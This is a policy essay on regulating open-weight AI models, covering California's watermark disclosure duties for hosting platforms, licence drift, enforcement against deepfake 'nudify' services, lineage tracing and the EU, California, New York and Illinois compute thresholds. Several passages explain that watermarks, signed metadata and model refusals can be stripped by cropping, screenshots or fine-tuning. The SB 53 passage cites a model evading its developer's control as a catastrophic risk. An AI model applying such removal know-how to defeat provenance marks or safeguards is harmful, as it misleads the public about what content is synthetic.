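From 1 January 2027 the Act will also apply to hosting platforms. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), a hosting platform "shall not knowingly make available" a generative AI system that does not place the required disclosures. The definition of a hosting platform is missing a word or two, but it evidently covers any website or app that offers the source code or weights of such a system for download. The definition sets no minimum size, so it could cover a university's file server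 as well as Hugging Face.

SB 1000 left this sentence unchanged but greatly increased its effect. When only systems with more than a million users needed disclosures, a platform had to consider only a few large providers. Now it has to consider nearly every image, video and audio model it hosts. Read literally, the sentence would even ban language models, whose output carries no disclosures because the Act requires none for text, though a court would surely reject that reading.

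Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an open image model on old botanical drawings and uploads the new weights, but leaves out the original developer's script for writing hidden data into every picture. If nobody at the hosting platform has looked at the upload, the platform is making a non-compliant system available, but not knowingly. Hugging Face listed about 1.9 million models in August 2025, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026). A platform of that size surely knows that some of its models lack disclosures, but it does not know that this particular model does.

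A researcher then sends the platform a hundred pictures generated with the model, none containing hidden data, and instructions for repeating the test. Once an employee has read the message and confirmed the result, the platform knows the relevant fact. The employee probably doesn't also need to know about the law. California's Penal Code defines "knowingly" to require knowledge of the facts but not knowledge that the act is unlawful, and a court might well read this civil statute the same way. The Act gives a provider 72 hours to respond to a discovery but sets no period for a hosting platform, so taking the model down promptly is the safe course.

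It is harder to say what the platform knows if the hobbyist's description includes "watermark removed" but no employee has read it. Storing a sentence on a server does not obviously count as knowing what it means. The platform's position would be much worse if its staff had promoted the model on the front page, or had ignored a warning from its own software about the phrase.

Platforms therefore have a reason not to test the models they host, since hosting a model becomes unlawful once a test shows them that it doesn't add the required disclosures. The provision that excuses providers from monitoring does not mention platforms, but the Act does not require platforms to monitor either. A cautious platform might ask uploaders to declare whether their models add disclosures and then investigate complaints, while a more cautious one might block downloads of image models in California.

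Platforms owe $5,000 per violation, and the clause that counts each day as a separate violation does not apply to them. But their risk is hard to estimate because the Act doesn't specify whether a violation is one model or one download. If people download a model a thousand times after the platform learns of the problem, the penalty could be $5,000 or $5 million.

### Hidden marks when users hold the weights

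Even a careful platform has to decide what makes an open model compliant. The weights produce the picture, but separate code usually adds the hidden data, and a user can delete that code as easily as a safety filter.

One of the two main kinds of mark is metadata, which is information attached to the file, often with a digital signature that reveals tampering. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that metadata under C2PA, the leading industry standard, shows signs of tampering but can still be removed. WITNESS explains that the signature is tied to the file's exact bytes, so even cropping a picture breaks it. Editing software can write a new record that links back to the old one, but often doesn't.

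The other kind, a watermark, is a pattern hidden in the picture or sound itself. It can survive the loss of metadata, but the Assembly committee's analysis describes watermarks as fairly easy to remove with screenshots, file compression or editing software. People can also fake them by passing a real photograph through an AI system that returns it unchanged except for the mark. A developer can train a model to produce watermarked pictures without separate code, which makes the mark harder to switch off. But a user with the weights can still remove it by fine-tuning the model, much as people remove refusals.

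Signatures pose a further problem for open models because the signer needs a secret key. If the publisher includes the key with the model, anyone can use it to sign forged records, and if the publisher keeps the key, copies running on other people's computers cannot sign anything in the publisher's name.

No current mark on an open model is therefore "extraordinarily difficult to remove" for a user who wants to remove it. SB 1000 requires this only "to the extent it is technically feasible". The most plausible reading is that an open publisher must include the best practical mark and leave it on by default. The alternative reading, that nobody may publish an open image model in California, fits poorly with a separate rule that bans platforms from hosting such models only if they are non-compliant.

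Marks that are easy to remove are still useful because many people, such as someone making a birthday card, have no reason to remove them and will probably leave the default settings alone. Forgers will remove them, though, and WITNESS warns that if only some AI content carries marks, the public may learn to distrust the marks altogether.

### The European code

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is a voluntary guide to the marking duty in Article 50 of the AI Act. It generally calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on images, audio and video. Unlike the Californian rules, it also covers text, for which a watermark alone is enough because plain text cannot carry metadata.

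Article 50 applies to systems, so a developer who publishes only weights has no marking duty. The code encourages such developers to make compliance easier for companies that build on their models. Developers can also sign up to the code voluntarily to show that their marking methods meet the Act's requirements. A company that turns the weights into an image app may rely on the developer's watermark, but remains responsible if it doesn't work. The code requires secret keys to be kept confidential, except where this is not possible, such as in local deployment.

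GitHub and its partners recommended the code as a model for California. They said that under the code, an open-source developer does enough by describing good practice for downstream users in the documentation. SB 1000 now requires something similar when a model is licensed, but adds a duty to act on known violations.

*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), published by Senator Josh Becker's office, includes a statement in which the chairs of the European group on marking describe their rules as aligned with California's. That is fair for the marks themselves, but California puts duties on the publisher, the licensee and the hosting platform, while the European marking duty falls on the company that supplies the finished system.

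### Licences that forbid certain uses

Some developers voluntarily try to restrict later users. A responsible-AI licence, often called a RAIL, lets people use and modify a model but forbids certain uses. Other developers publish a separate acceptable-use policy. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) analysed 77 clauses from seven such licences and found that nearly all simply prohibit a use. Almost every licence covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

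*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found RAIL licences on only 12.1 percent of the models it studied, compared with 61.5 percent for ordinary open-source licences. It also found that the wording of RAIL restrictions varies between licences, so a company that combines several models may have to follow several versions of the same prohibition.

Suppose the developer in the hiring example had forbidden unlawful discrimination in its licence, and the vendor's tool then ranked women lower. The developer could sue the vendor under the licence, but a rejected applicant generally could not, because she is not a party to it. She would have to rely on discrimination law. The developer has little reason to spend money on a lawsuit for her benefit.

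Suing a user who breaks a licence might not achieve much. The strongest claim would be for copyright infringement, since the user may lose the right to copy the work. For a registered work, US courts can award between $750 and $30,000 without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. But Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, doubt that weights qualify for copyright, because it requires a human author. No court has settled the question. If weights don't qualify, people may not need the developer's permission to copy them.

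The developer would then have to sue for breach of contract, which requires the user to have agreed to the terms. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Making people tick a box before downloading helps, but someone who gets the file from a friend or another website never ticks it. Ordinary contract damages would also be small, because they compensate the developer for its own losses, and a developer that gives a model away loses little money when someone misuses it.

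A use policy published beside a standard open-source licence is weaker still. Chae and colleagues give the example of Alibaba's Qwen models, most of which have an Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba also has a policy that forbids certain uses, but the models' documentation doesn't mention it. The Apache licence grants broad rights without such limits, so it probably overrides the policy. To fix this, they propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for AI models that includes the use policy. A developer who adopted it might lose the European exemption.

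### What survives copying

A restriction also has to reach the people it is meant to bind. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced what happens to licences as people reuse AI models. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face, then searched GitHub for software that used any of 9,112 popular models. They checked the code against about 11,000 patterns to confirm that each program loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 software repositories, whose licences they compared with those of the models.

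By the study's criteria, 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5 percent) violated the model's licence. In most of these cases, the model had an AI-specific licence, often one restricting use, and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4 percent of applications built on models with AI-specific licences kept that type of licence. The study calls this loss of terms "licence drift".

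The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as a violation. The rate fell to 3.2 percent with a compatibility table based on the EU's licensing tool, and to 1.1 percent with one from an earlier study. The difference arises mainly because Jewitt and colleagues took account of the AI licences' requirement to pass their terms on, which the older tables were not designed to capture. An application's author may also have meant the permissive licence to cover only the application's code, while the program fetches the model from Hugging Face under its original terms. The study therefore shows that applications' licences often omit the restrictions, but it does not show that people use the models in forbidden ways.

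Something similar happens when people modify the models themselves. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which examined about two million models on Hugging Face, found that restrictive licences, such as those for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, tend to be replaced by permissive ones as developers build one model from another. The paper suggests that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

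Even simple licence terms are often dropped when a model is passed on. MIT and Apache licences require people who redistribute a work to include the licence text and keep certain notices. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that 95.8 percent of models labelled with a permissive licence lacked the full text. Where a model did have the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75 percent of the applications using it kept the notice. The notice that California now requires with each licence could be lost in the same way. If a publisher puts it in a text file beside the weights, most people who get the model second-hand will probably never see it.

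Model cards, the pages that describe a model and its limits, have the same weakness. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, but only 75.2 percent included specific safety information and 21.2 percent referred to a use policy. More popular models were no better documented than others.

They also describe "documentation decay", in which safety information gets separated from a model as people modify and re-release it. They argue that this happens but do not measure it. In the hiring example, the original developer might warn in the model card that the model judges people with foreign names less favourably. The consultancy fine-tunes the model and writes a new card about its skill at reading CVs, without repeating the warning. The vendor reads only the new card. A statement that a system is not meant for hiring may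 be lost in the same way, and duties under the AI Act can depend on that statement.

Chae and colleagues suggest signing model cards cryptographically and having hosting platforms automatically copy information about a model's origins to each new version. A platform could do this without judging whether any model is lawful, and it would help an honest vendor find the original warning. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origins could still upload the weights as a new model with a blank card.

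## Which uses a regulator can detect and punish

Someone who hides a modified model's origins behind a blank card, then uses the model unlawfully, has little to fear if nobody finds out. A rule on uses works only if four conditions hold:

1. Somebody detects the unlawful use.
2. The authorities can trace it to a particular person or company.
3. That person or company is within reach of the law.
4. The sanction stops the harm or deters others from causing it.

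Economists who study crime compare what an offender gains with the penalty the offender can expect. If d, t and r are the chances of detection, tracing and reach, a penalty S outweighs a gain G only if

d × t × r × S > G.

As an invented example, suppose the three chances for a company are 50, 95 and 95 percent. Their product is about 45 percent, so the penalty must be a little over twice the gain. If the chances for a private person are 2, 20 and 50 percent, the product is 0.2 percent, and the penalty must be 500 times the gain. If the real chances are anything like the second set, a legislature cannot make up for poor detection with larger fines.

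### An employer, a bank or a hospital

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on systems. Such authorities already check the safety of toys and electrical goods on sale. *Article 74* (Future of Life Institute) applies EU product surveillance law to every "operator" of an AI system, a term that covers both deployers and providers. An authority can therefore investigate the employer that uses a hiring tool as well as the vendor that sells it.

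If the vendor's tool ranks women below equally qualified men in 2028, a rejected applicant can complain to the authority. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may do so. The authority can then obtain the vendor's documentation, data sets and source code, and require the vendor to correct the tool. The Act also requires the employer to keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months and to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them.

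Access to records matters because each applicant sees only her own rejection. If the tool shortlists 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, an employer with 50 applicants of each sex will shortlist about 15 men and 12 women, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 applicants of each sex, it would shortlist about 1,500 men and 1,200 women. That gap is almost seven times its standard error (the usual measure of random variation), and chance would almost never produce one that large. Few employers receive that many applications for similar jobs, but an authority could combine records from several.

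The authority may also hear from the provider, which must report serious incidents. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*.

The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of most provider and deployer duties. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €60 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms, so a vendor with a turnover of €4 million could owe at most €120,000. That vendor may worry more about an order to correct the tool than about the fine. When setting a fine, the authority must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional and how far the company cooperated. A company that gives the authority misleading information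 risks a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover.

The July 2026 amendment added fines for breaching Article 25(2) and (4), which impose duties to help a later provider with information and access. An open-model developer who ignores a hiring vendor's request for a written agreement may now face a fine, but it is unclear how an authority would treat a developer with hundreds of such requests.

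Enforcement against banks and hospitals differs somewhat from enforcement against private employers. Marcelin (2026) notes in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that a separate authority may check high-risk systems used by financial institutions. That should make violations easier to detect, because a bank's supervisor already inspects its records. A public hospital may escape fines, since each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies. It would still have to obey an order to correct or stop using a system, and is unlikely to defy one.

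A regulator has more trouble enforcing the Act against a foreign vendor. The Act covers providers "irrespective of whether" they are established in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but an authority may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European office or assets. The authority can still act against the European employer that uses the tool, and the employer can switch to another vendor.

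Even an identifiable organisation can use AI without anyone noticing. A recruiter might run an open model on a laptop to sort CVs. No vendor has documented the system, the employer's managers may not know about it, and the rejected applicants are unlikely to hear of it. A complaint could lead the authority to the right employer, but there may be no logs to examine.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties, and they have no enforcement record yet. Many of the enforcers are not ready. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, only nine had designated both required types by 17 June 2026, while twelve had made partial progress and six had designated none. In September 2026, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) described member states as still working out their arrangements.

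The contact points on the Commission's list also have different expertise. Italy named its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer protection body and Lithuania its communications regulator. Other national authorities may share the work, but a cybersecurity agency will need help to judge whether a hiring tool treats women fairly.

### A modified model on a home computer

The AI Act excludes personal use, so its enforcement provisions do not apply to a private person who runs a modified model at home. Other laws may still forbid what the person does, but no company logs the requests, so the use itself leaves little to detect. The user can also remove the model's safeguards.

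Casper and colleagues explain that even researchers find it hard to track the spread, use and effects of open-weight models. Several people in different countries may each modify and republish a model before it reaches the person who misuses it, so it is hard to determine who is accountable. Download counts reveal little about use, since one download may produce no pictures or thousands. Tse and colleagues add that developers cannot trace a specific misuse to its source, so a victim gains little by asking them who made an image.

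The best evidence about this kind of use comes from what people share openly. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) looked for downloadable variants of image models made to depict real people. They collected the records of every variant that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a hosting platform popular with users of image models. By December 2024 there were 34,439, with about 14.9 million downloads since November 2022, an average of roughly 430 each. Most were small add-on files, not whole models.

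The researchers then searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They excluded rarely used variants and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, based on their names and descriptions. About 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, 96 percent of them women. None of the model descriptions they examined on Hugging Face mentioned consent. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

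The study does not show how many sexual images people made. Hawkins and colleagues generated none themselves, for ethical reasons, and a variant that depicts an actor can also produce a harmless portrait. Only 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy", but Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide a sexual purpose. Hawkins and colleagues also could not count variants that people exchanged in private groups.

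The uploaders would be easier to pursue than the users because only 2,804 accounts had published the "Celebrity" variants, and one account had published 975 of them. But an account name doesn't establish a person's legal identity, and the uploaders had earned little that a regulator could confiscate, since tips for all the variants totaled roughly $1,500.

A private user also becomes easier to catch after sharing a picture. In February 2024, AI-generated nude images of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school. In such a case, teachers and police can ask who sent the pictures to whom without knowing which model produced them. The authorities therefore have a reasonable chance of catching and punishing people who share such images among acquaintances, but very little chance with someone who never shows them to anybody or who posts them anonymously from another country.

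### San Francisco's suit against "nudify" websites

Many people who want such images pay a website to make them, and websites are easier to find than people who run a model themselves. In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 sites that turned photographs of clothed women and girls into nude images. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). Chiu's office said people had built such tools by further training free, open-source image models on pornography and child sexual abuse material.

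The suit relied on state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, "revenge" pornography and child pornography, and on California's Unfair Competition Law, so it did not need a rule about AI models.

The sites were easy to detect because they had to attract customers. Identifying the people behind them took longer, and the city named several previously unknown owners only in March 2025. The main difficulty was taking action against the many defendants outside the United States. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2024) that she expected this problem, but that if those defendants ignored the suit, the city might win by default and obtain orders against the companies that registered their domain names, hosted their sites and processed their payments.

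The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports the first results, which came in mid-2025. Briver LLC, which the city accused of running two of the sites, accepted a permanent ban on operating any such site and agreed to pay $100,000. Ten of the most visited sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, and some domain registrars had helped take sites down without waiting for a judgment.

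Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that by February 2026 the city had served eight defendants and settled with two. The city expected default judgments against at least three more and was still trying to serve another. Eleven sites had shut down, "at least in California".

The suit is good evidence that a city can close harmful services without restricting the model weights. Removing the underlying image models from hosting platforms would have inconvenienced every illustrator who used them, and the site owners would still have had their copies. The huge number of visits also suggests that many customers wanted a simple website. Some of them would probably give up if they had to install and run a model themselves.

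The site closures are weaker evidence that this kind of enforcement reduces the harm overall. A count of closed sites does not measure how many images people still make, and only one more site closed between June 2025 and February 2026. The models remain available to anyone who wants to open a new site. The suit also did not solve the problem for individual victims because, as Chiu explained, it is almost impossible to determine which website produced a given picture. The city could act because it did not have to link specific pictures to specific sites.

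### App stores, clouds, payments and regulated sectors

A February 2026 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* proposed enforcing rules on use at app stores, cloud services and payment systems, and in regulated sectors such as banking. The idea is attractive because most harmful services reach their customers through a few large companies. Regulators can identify these companies, which have a lot to lose even when the people who run the services have little to lose.

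| Point of enforcement | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | Apps that sell or advertise a forbidden use | Websites, and apps that look ordinary |
| Cloud services | Customers who rent many powerful chips | Models that run on people's own machines |
| Payment systems | Services that charge | Free tools and files |
| Regulated sectors | Licensed banks, hospitals and similar bodies | Everyone without a licence |

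San Francisco has since turned to app stores. In May 2026 the American privacy group EPIC joined 55 other civil society organisations in asking state attorneys general to act against Apple and Google for offering "nudify" apps (EPIC, 2026). In July Chiu demanded that the two companies remove 13 apps and stop processing payments for the apps' developers. According to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, Google removed all five of the apps on its store. Apple removed three of its eight and told four other developers to fix violations or face removal.

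That is much faster than suing each developer, but the stores had already approved the apps. Developers advertised most of them as face-swap tools. TechSpot also describes a study by Cornell and Georgetown researchers, who found 420 face-swap apps and tested 155. About 70 percent let users put a face on a nude image without any technical safeguard, and none openly advertised that use. A rule based on an app's stated purpose would miss all of these apps, as would a reviewer who read only the description. Testing is more reliable, but it costs more, and an app can change after approval.

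Payment companies may have the strongest influence over businesses that cannot operate without them. In May 2025 Civitai, which had hosted most of the variants in *Deepfakes on Demand*, banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. The ban did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Payment companies may also be too cautious, because they lose very little by refusing a lawful customer, who may have no court or regulator to turn to. In the United States, government pressure on these companies also raises a legal question. The Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025), a report on the Briver settlement, noted experts' warnings that such litigation could lead to free-speech challenges under the First Amendment.

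Cloud services are more useful to a regulator for the most capable language models than for image models. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so their misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Anyone without enough computing power has to rent it, usually by giving a cloud company a name and a means of payment. The company may know who the customer is but not which model is running, and it would have to look into customers' private work to find out. Cloud services also become less useful to regulators as smaller models improve and home computers get faster.

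Someone who downloads a free model from a hosting platform, or gets it from a friend, and runs it at home passes through none of these four points. A hostile government or a criminal group with its own hardware can avoid them too. The proposal suits harms that somebody sells at scale, and it would probably reduce the number of casual offenders, but it does little to stop a person who needs only one working copy. California's new duties for hosting platforms come closer to reaching that person, but only if they have not yet downloaded the model.

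### Tracing one model's descent from another

Technical tests can sometimes reveal where a model came from even if its documentation has been deleted. A fine-tuned model's weights are usually much closer to the original's than a separately trained model's weights are. A statistical test can therefore compare two models' weights to estimate whether they were trained independently. Casper and colleagues report that comparing a single pair takes little computation. Developers can also watermark a model's weights or behaviour so that they can recognise the model later.

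Suppose the hiring tool's vendor claims to have trained its own model, but a test finds that the model descends from the 70-billion-parameter one. The regulator could then read the original developer's warning that its model judges people with foreign names less favourably, and check whether the hiring tool does the same. A developer could also use the test result to enforce a licence.

The tests are much less reliable when a model has several parents. People often make new models by blending the weights of existing ones, and Casper and colleagues note that current methods mostly assume a single parent. These methods also have trouble with distilled models, which may have a different architecture from their teachers, and with models whose origins someone has deliberately disguised. Ordinary modifications can make a watermark undetectable. Some newer methods work from a model's outputs, which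 might eventually help when an investigator cannot obtain the weights.

Searching a whole platform is harder than testing one suspicion. By current methods, mapping the family relationships on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and every test makes some mistakes. Suppose a test wrongly links unrelated models once in 10,000 comparisons. If an investigator has one suspected parent in mind, that is strong evidence. If the investigator compares a model with all 1.9 million on the platform, the test will produce about 190 false matches:

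1,900,000 ÷ 10,000 = 190.

Developers have done little to make tracing easier. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for the ten most downloaded language model families released in 2025, counting one family per organisation, and none of the reports mentioned methods for tracing a model's origins. Some developers may use such methods without reporting them.

Even a perfect test of whether one model descends from another could not identify who changed the model, who ran it or which of its many copies produced a particular picture. The middle-school students in California would have learned nothing useful from it. Tracing is most useful when an authority already suspects a company and has the power to demand its weights, and the other conditions are also easiest to meet in those cases.

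### Punishment after the fact

A defender of use-based rules can reply that most criminal law also works after the fact. The police rarely prevent a fraud or a murder, and many offenders are never caught, but nobody concludes that legislatures should repeal the laws against those crimes. On this view, critics hold AI rules to a standard that no other law meets.

The reply is right about most misuse of open models. A fraudster who uses a model to write letters still has to collect the money, and investigators can trace it as they did before. The objection that some harms are irreversible does not refute the reply. Chiu said of intimate images that "You can't unring the bell", but murder is also irreversible, and the law relies on punishment for it because each murder harms a limited number of people and deterrence keeps the number of murders down.

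Deterrence works less well when even one offence would be intolerable. Suppose 100,000 people could misuse a model to cause some harm, and the threat of punishment, together with ordinary decency, stops 99.99 percent of them. Ten remain:

100,000 × 0.0001 = 10.

An enforcement record that would be an astonishing success against burglary would be catastrophic if the harm were an engineered pandemic. The authorities might not detect such an attack until people fell ill.

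Financial penalties also have a limited deterrent effect, because a company can lose no more than it owns. If a company with €50 million in assets uses a model carelessly, with a 1 percent chance each year of causing €10 billion of damage, the expected damage is €100 million a year but the company's own expected loss is only €500,000. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only up to €500,000 a year on precautions, when far more would be worthwhile. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". The AI Act's fines don't solve this, because their ceilings depend mainly on turnover rather than on the damage. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but only up to the sum insured.

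Criminal law punishes attempts and conspiracies, and it forbids people to keep explosives or dangerous pathogens without permission, so the police can intervene before anyone is harmed. But these offences work best when there is evidence the police can find. A model's weights are easy to hide, and most people who have them are doing nothing wrong, so a ban on possessing them would be hard to enforce and unfair.

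If a harm would be too large to compensate, someone has to act before the model is used to cause it. If the developer does not withhold the weights, governments can control other things the attacker needs. For example, they can require laboratories that make DNA to order to check who is buying it and what the sequence could do. Those checks would not restrict open models, and they would also stop attackers who use a closed model or no model at all. They would not prevent cyberattacks, which may require only a computer and the model.

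## Capability thresholds as the alternative trigger

The main argument for rules that depend on capability is that if an attack requires only a computer and a model, the last reliable chance to prevent it comes before the weights are public. If a model could contribute to a harm too large to compensate, its developer should have duties before release, even if most people would use it harmlessly. A model built to mark homework would trigger these duties if it could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

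The argument does not extend to the hiring tool, whose harms a court can largely put right. Many of the argument's supporters accept that limit. According to *Responsibility follows control*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban on open weights and described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from restrictions on open ones, but that does not make it wrong to distinguish models by their capabilities. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making access to the American market depend on tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The tests would apply to all models, including Chinese open-weight ones.

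### Compute, tests and revenue

A statute needs something that developers and regulators can measure. Current laws use training compute, test results and the developer's revenue.

Compute is the easiest trigger to estimate early, because a developer chooses the number of parameters and the amount of text before training begins. Test results are a better indicator of danger, but they aren't available until the model exists. Revenue has no direct connection with danger, and legislatures use it mainly to spare small companies the paperwork.

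An early American definition, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, relied on capability. It covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares the order with other measures. The definition disregarded any safeguards the developer had added, which suited open weights because users can remove their safeguards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the state laws passed since then rely on a count of operations.

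### The European presumption

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This capability threshold rises as the best models improve. As a shortcut, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute, a number the Commission can change.

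If the developer of a model above the threshold disputes the presumption and the Commission rejects its argument, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of registered users. Counting registered users works much better for a model behind an API than for an open one, since nobody has to register to run a downloaded model.

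Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model, whatever its licence. The evaluation must include attempts to make the model misbehave, and the security must cover the model's physical infrastructure. Later training by the developer counts towards the model's total training compute, while modifications by outsiders fall under the separate one-third test.

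Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine those that refuse. A developer that has published the weights can comply with a recall only by deleting its own copies and asking hosting platforms to delete theirs.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws share most of their definitions. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general, adaptable model trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the European one, and Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, falls between them. The 70-billion-parameter model in the hiring example would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach the American threshold, sixteen times as many as its developer used.

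Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short transparency report by the time it deploys the model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer is a *large* frontier developer if its group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments in each transparency report.

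"Catastrophic risk" is narrowly defined as a model's material contribution to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control. An attack on a power grid would fall outside the cyberattack clause if a criminal directed the open model at every step. This is a large gap for open weights, where the main worry is human misuse.

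The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". California therefore measures marginal risk against what is available without foundation models, so publishers cannot justify a release by showing that a competitor's model already gives the same answers.

SB 53 has no open-source exemption. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which closely describes publishing weights. The Illinois definition is nearly identical.

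The size test could favour some open developers. A start-up funded by investors might spend heavily on training, give its models away and have revenue well below $500 million. It would have to report critical safety incidents and publish the short report, but it would not have to produce a framework or summarise any risk assessments. Meta and Alibaba would have the full set of duties for their first model above the threshold.

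California and Illinois count the operations used in the original training run plus those used in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

The rules are less clear when an outsider fine-tunes another developer's frontier model. The result still counts as a frontier model because its compute total includes the original training run. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, and a consultancy that adds 10^21 operations does not meet that definition. Illinois refers more loosely to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the specification. Since the specification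 counts the original run, a determined prosecutor could argue that the consultancy qualifies. A court would probably prefer the Californian reading, because otherwise anyone who fine-tuned a very large open model would have to file reports.

California leaves modifiers freer than the EU does. If the original model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, an outsider who modifies it takes on duties in the EU after using about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but in California only after using more than 10^26.

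New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version adopted much of the text of California's law, including its definition of covered models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that a revenue test for large developers replaced one based on compute. Companies that only host, license or build on other people's models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

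The negotiations removed provisions that mattered for open weights. An earlier bill, published by the New York State Senate, required large developers to describe how their tests assessed whether someone could modify the model, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, a provision with no equivalent in California's definition.

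Governor Kathy Hochul's signing memorandum, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident involving a model that an unaffiliated third party modified. This suggests that New York expects developers to report some incidents involving modified copies, but not to know everything that happened to those copies.

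Illinois went further by requiring a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as the first such requirement. Under the version the state Senate passed, which appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors may see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the company. They check whether the company complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework, but they don't certify that the model is safe. The company must keep the report for as long as the model "is deployed plus 5 years", a period with no obvious end if copies of the model keep circulating.

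| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Compute line (FLOP) | 10^25, a presumption | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
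| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Exemption for open models above the line | No | No | No | No |

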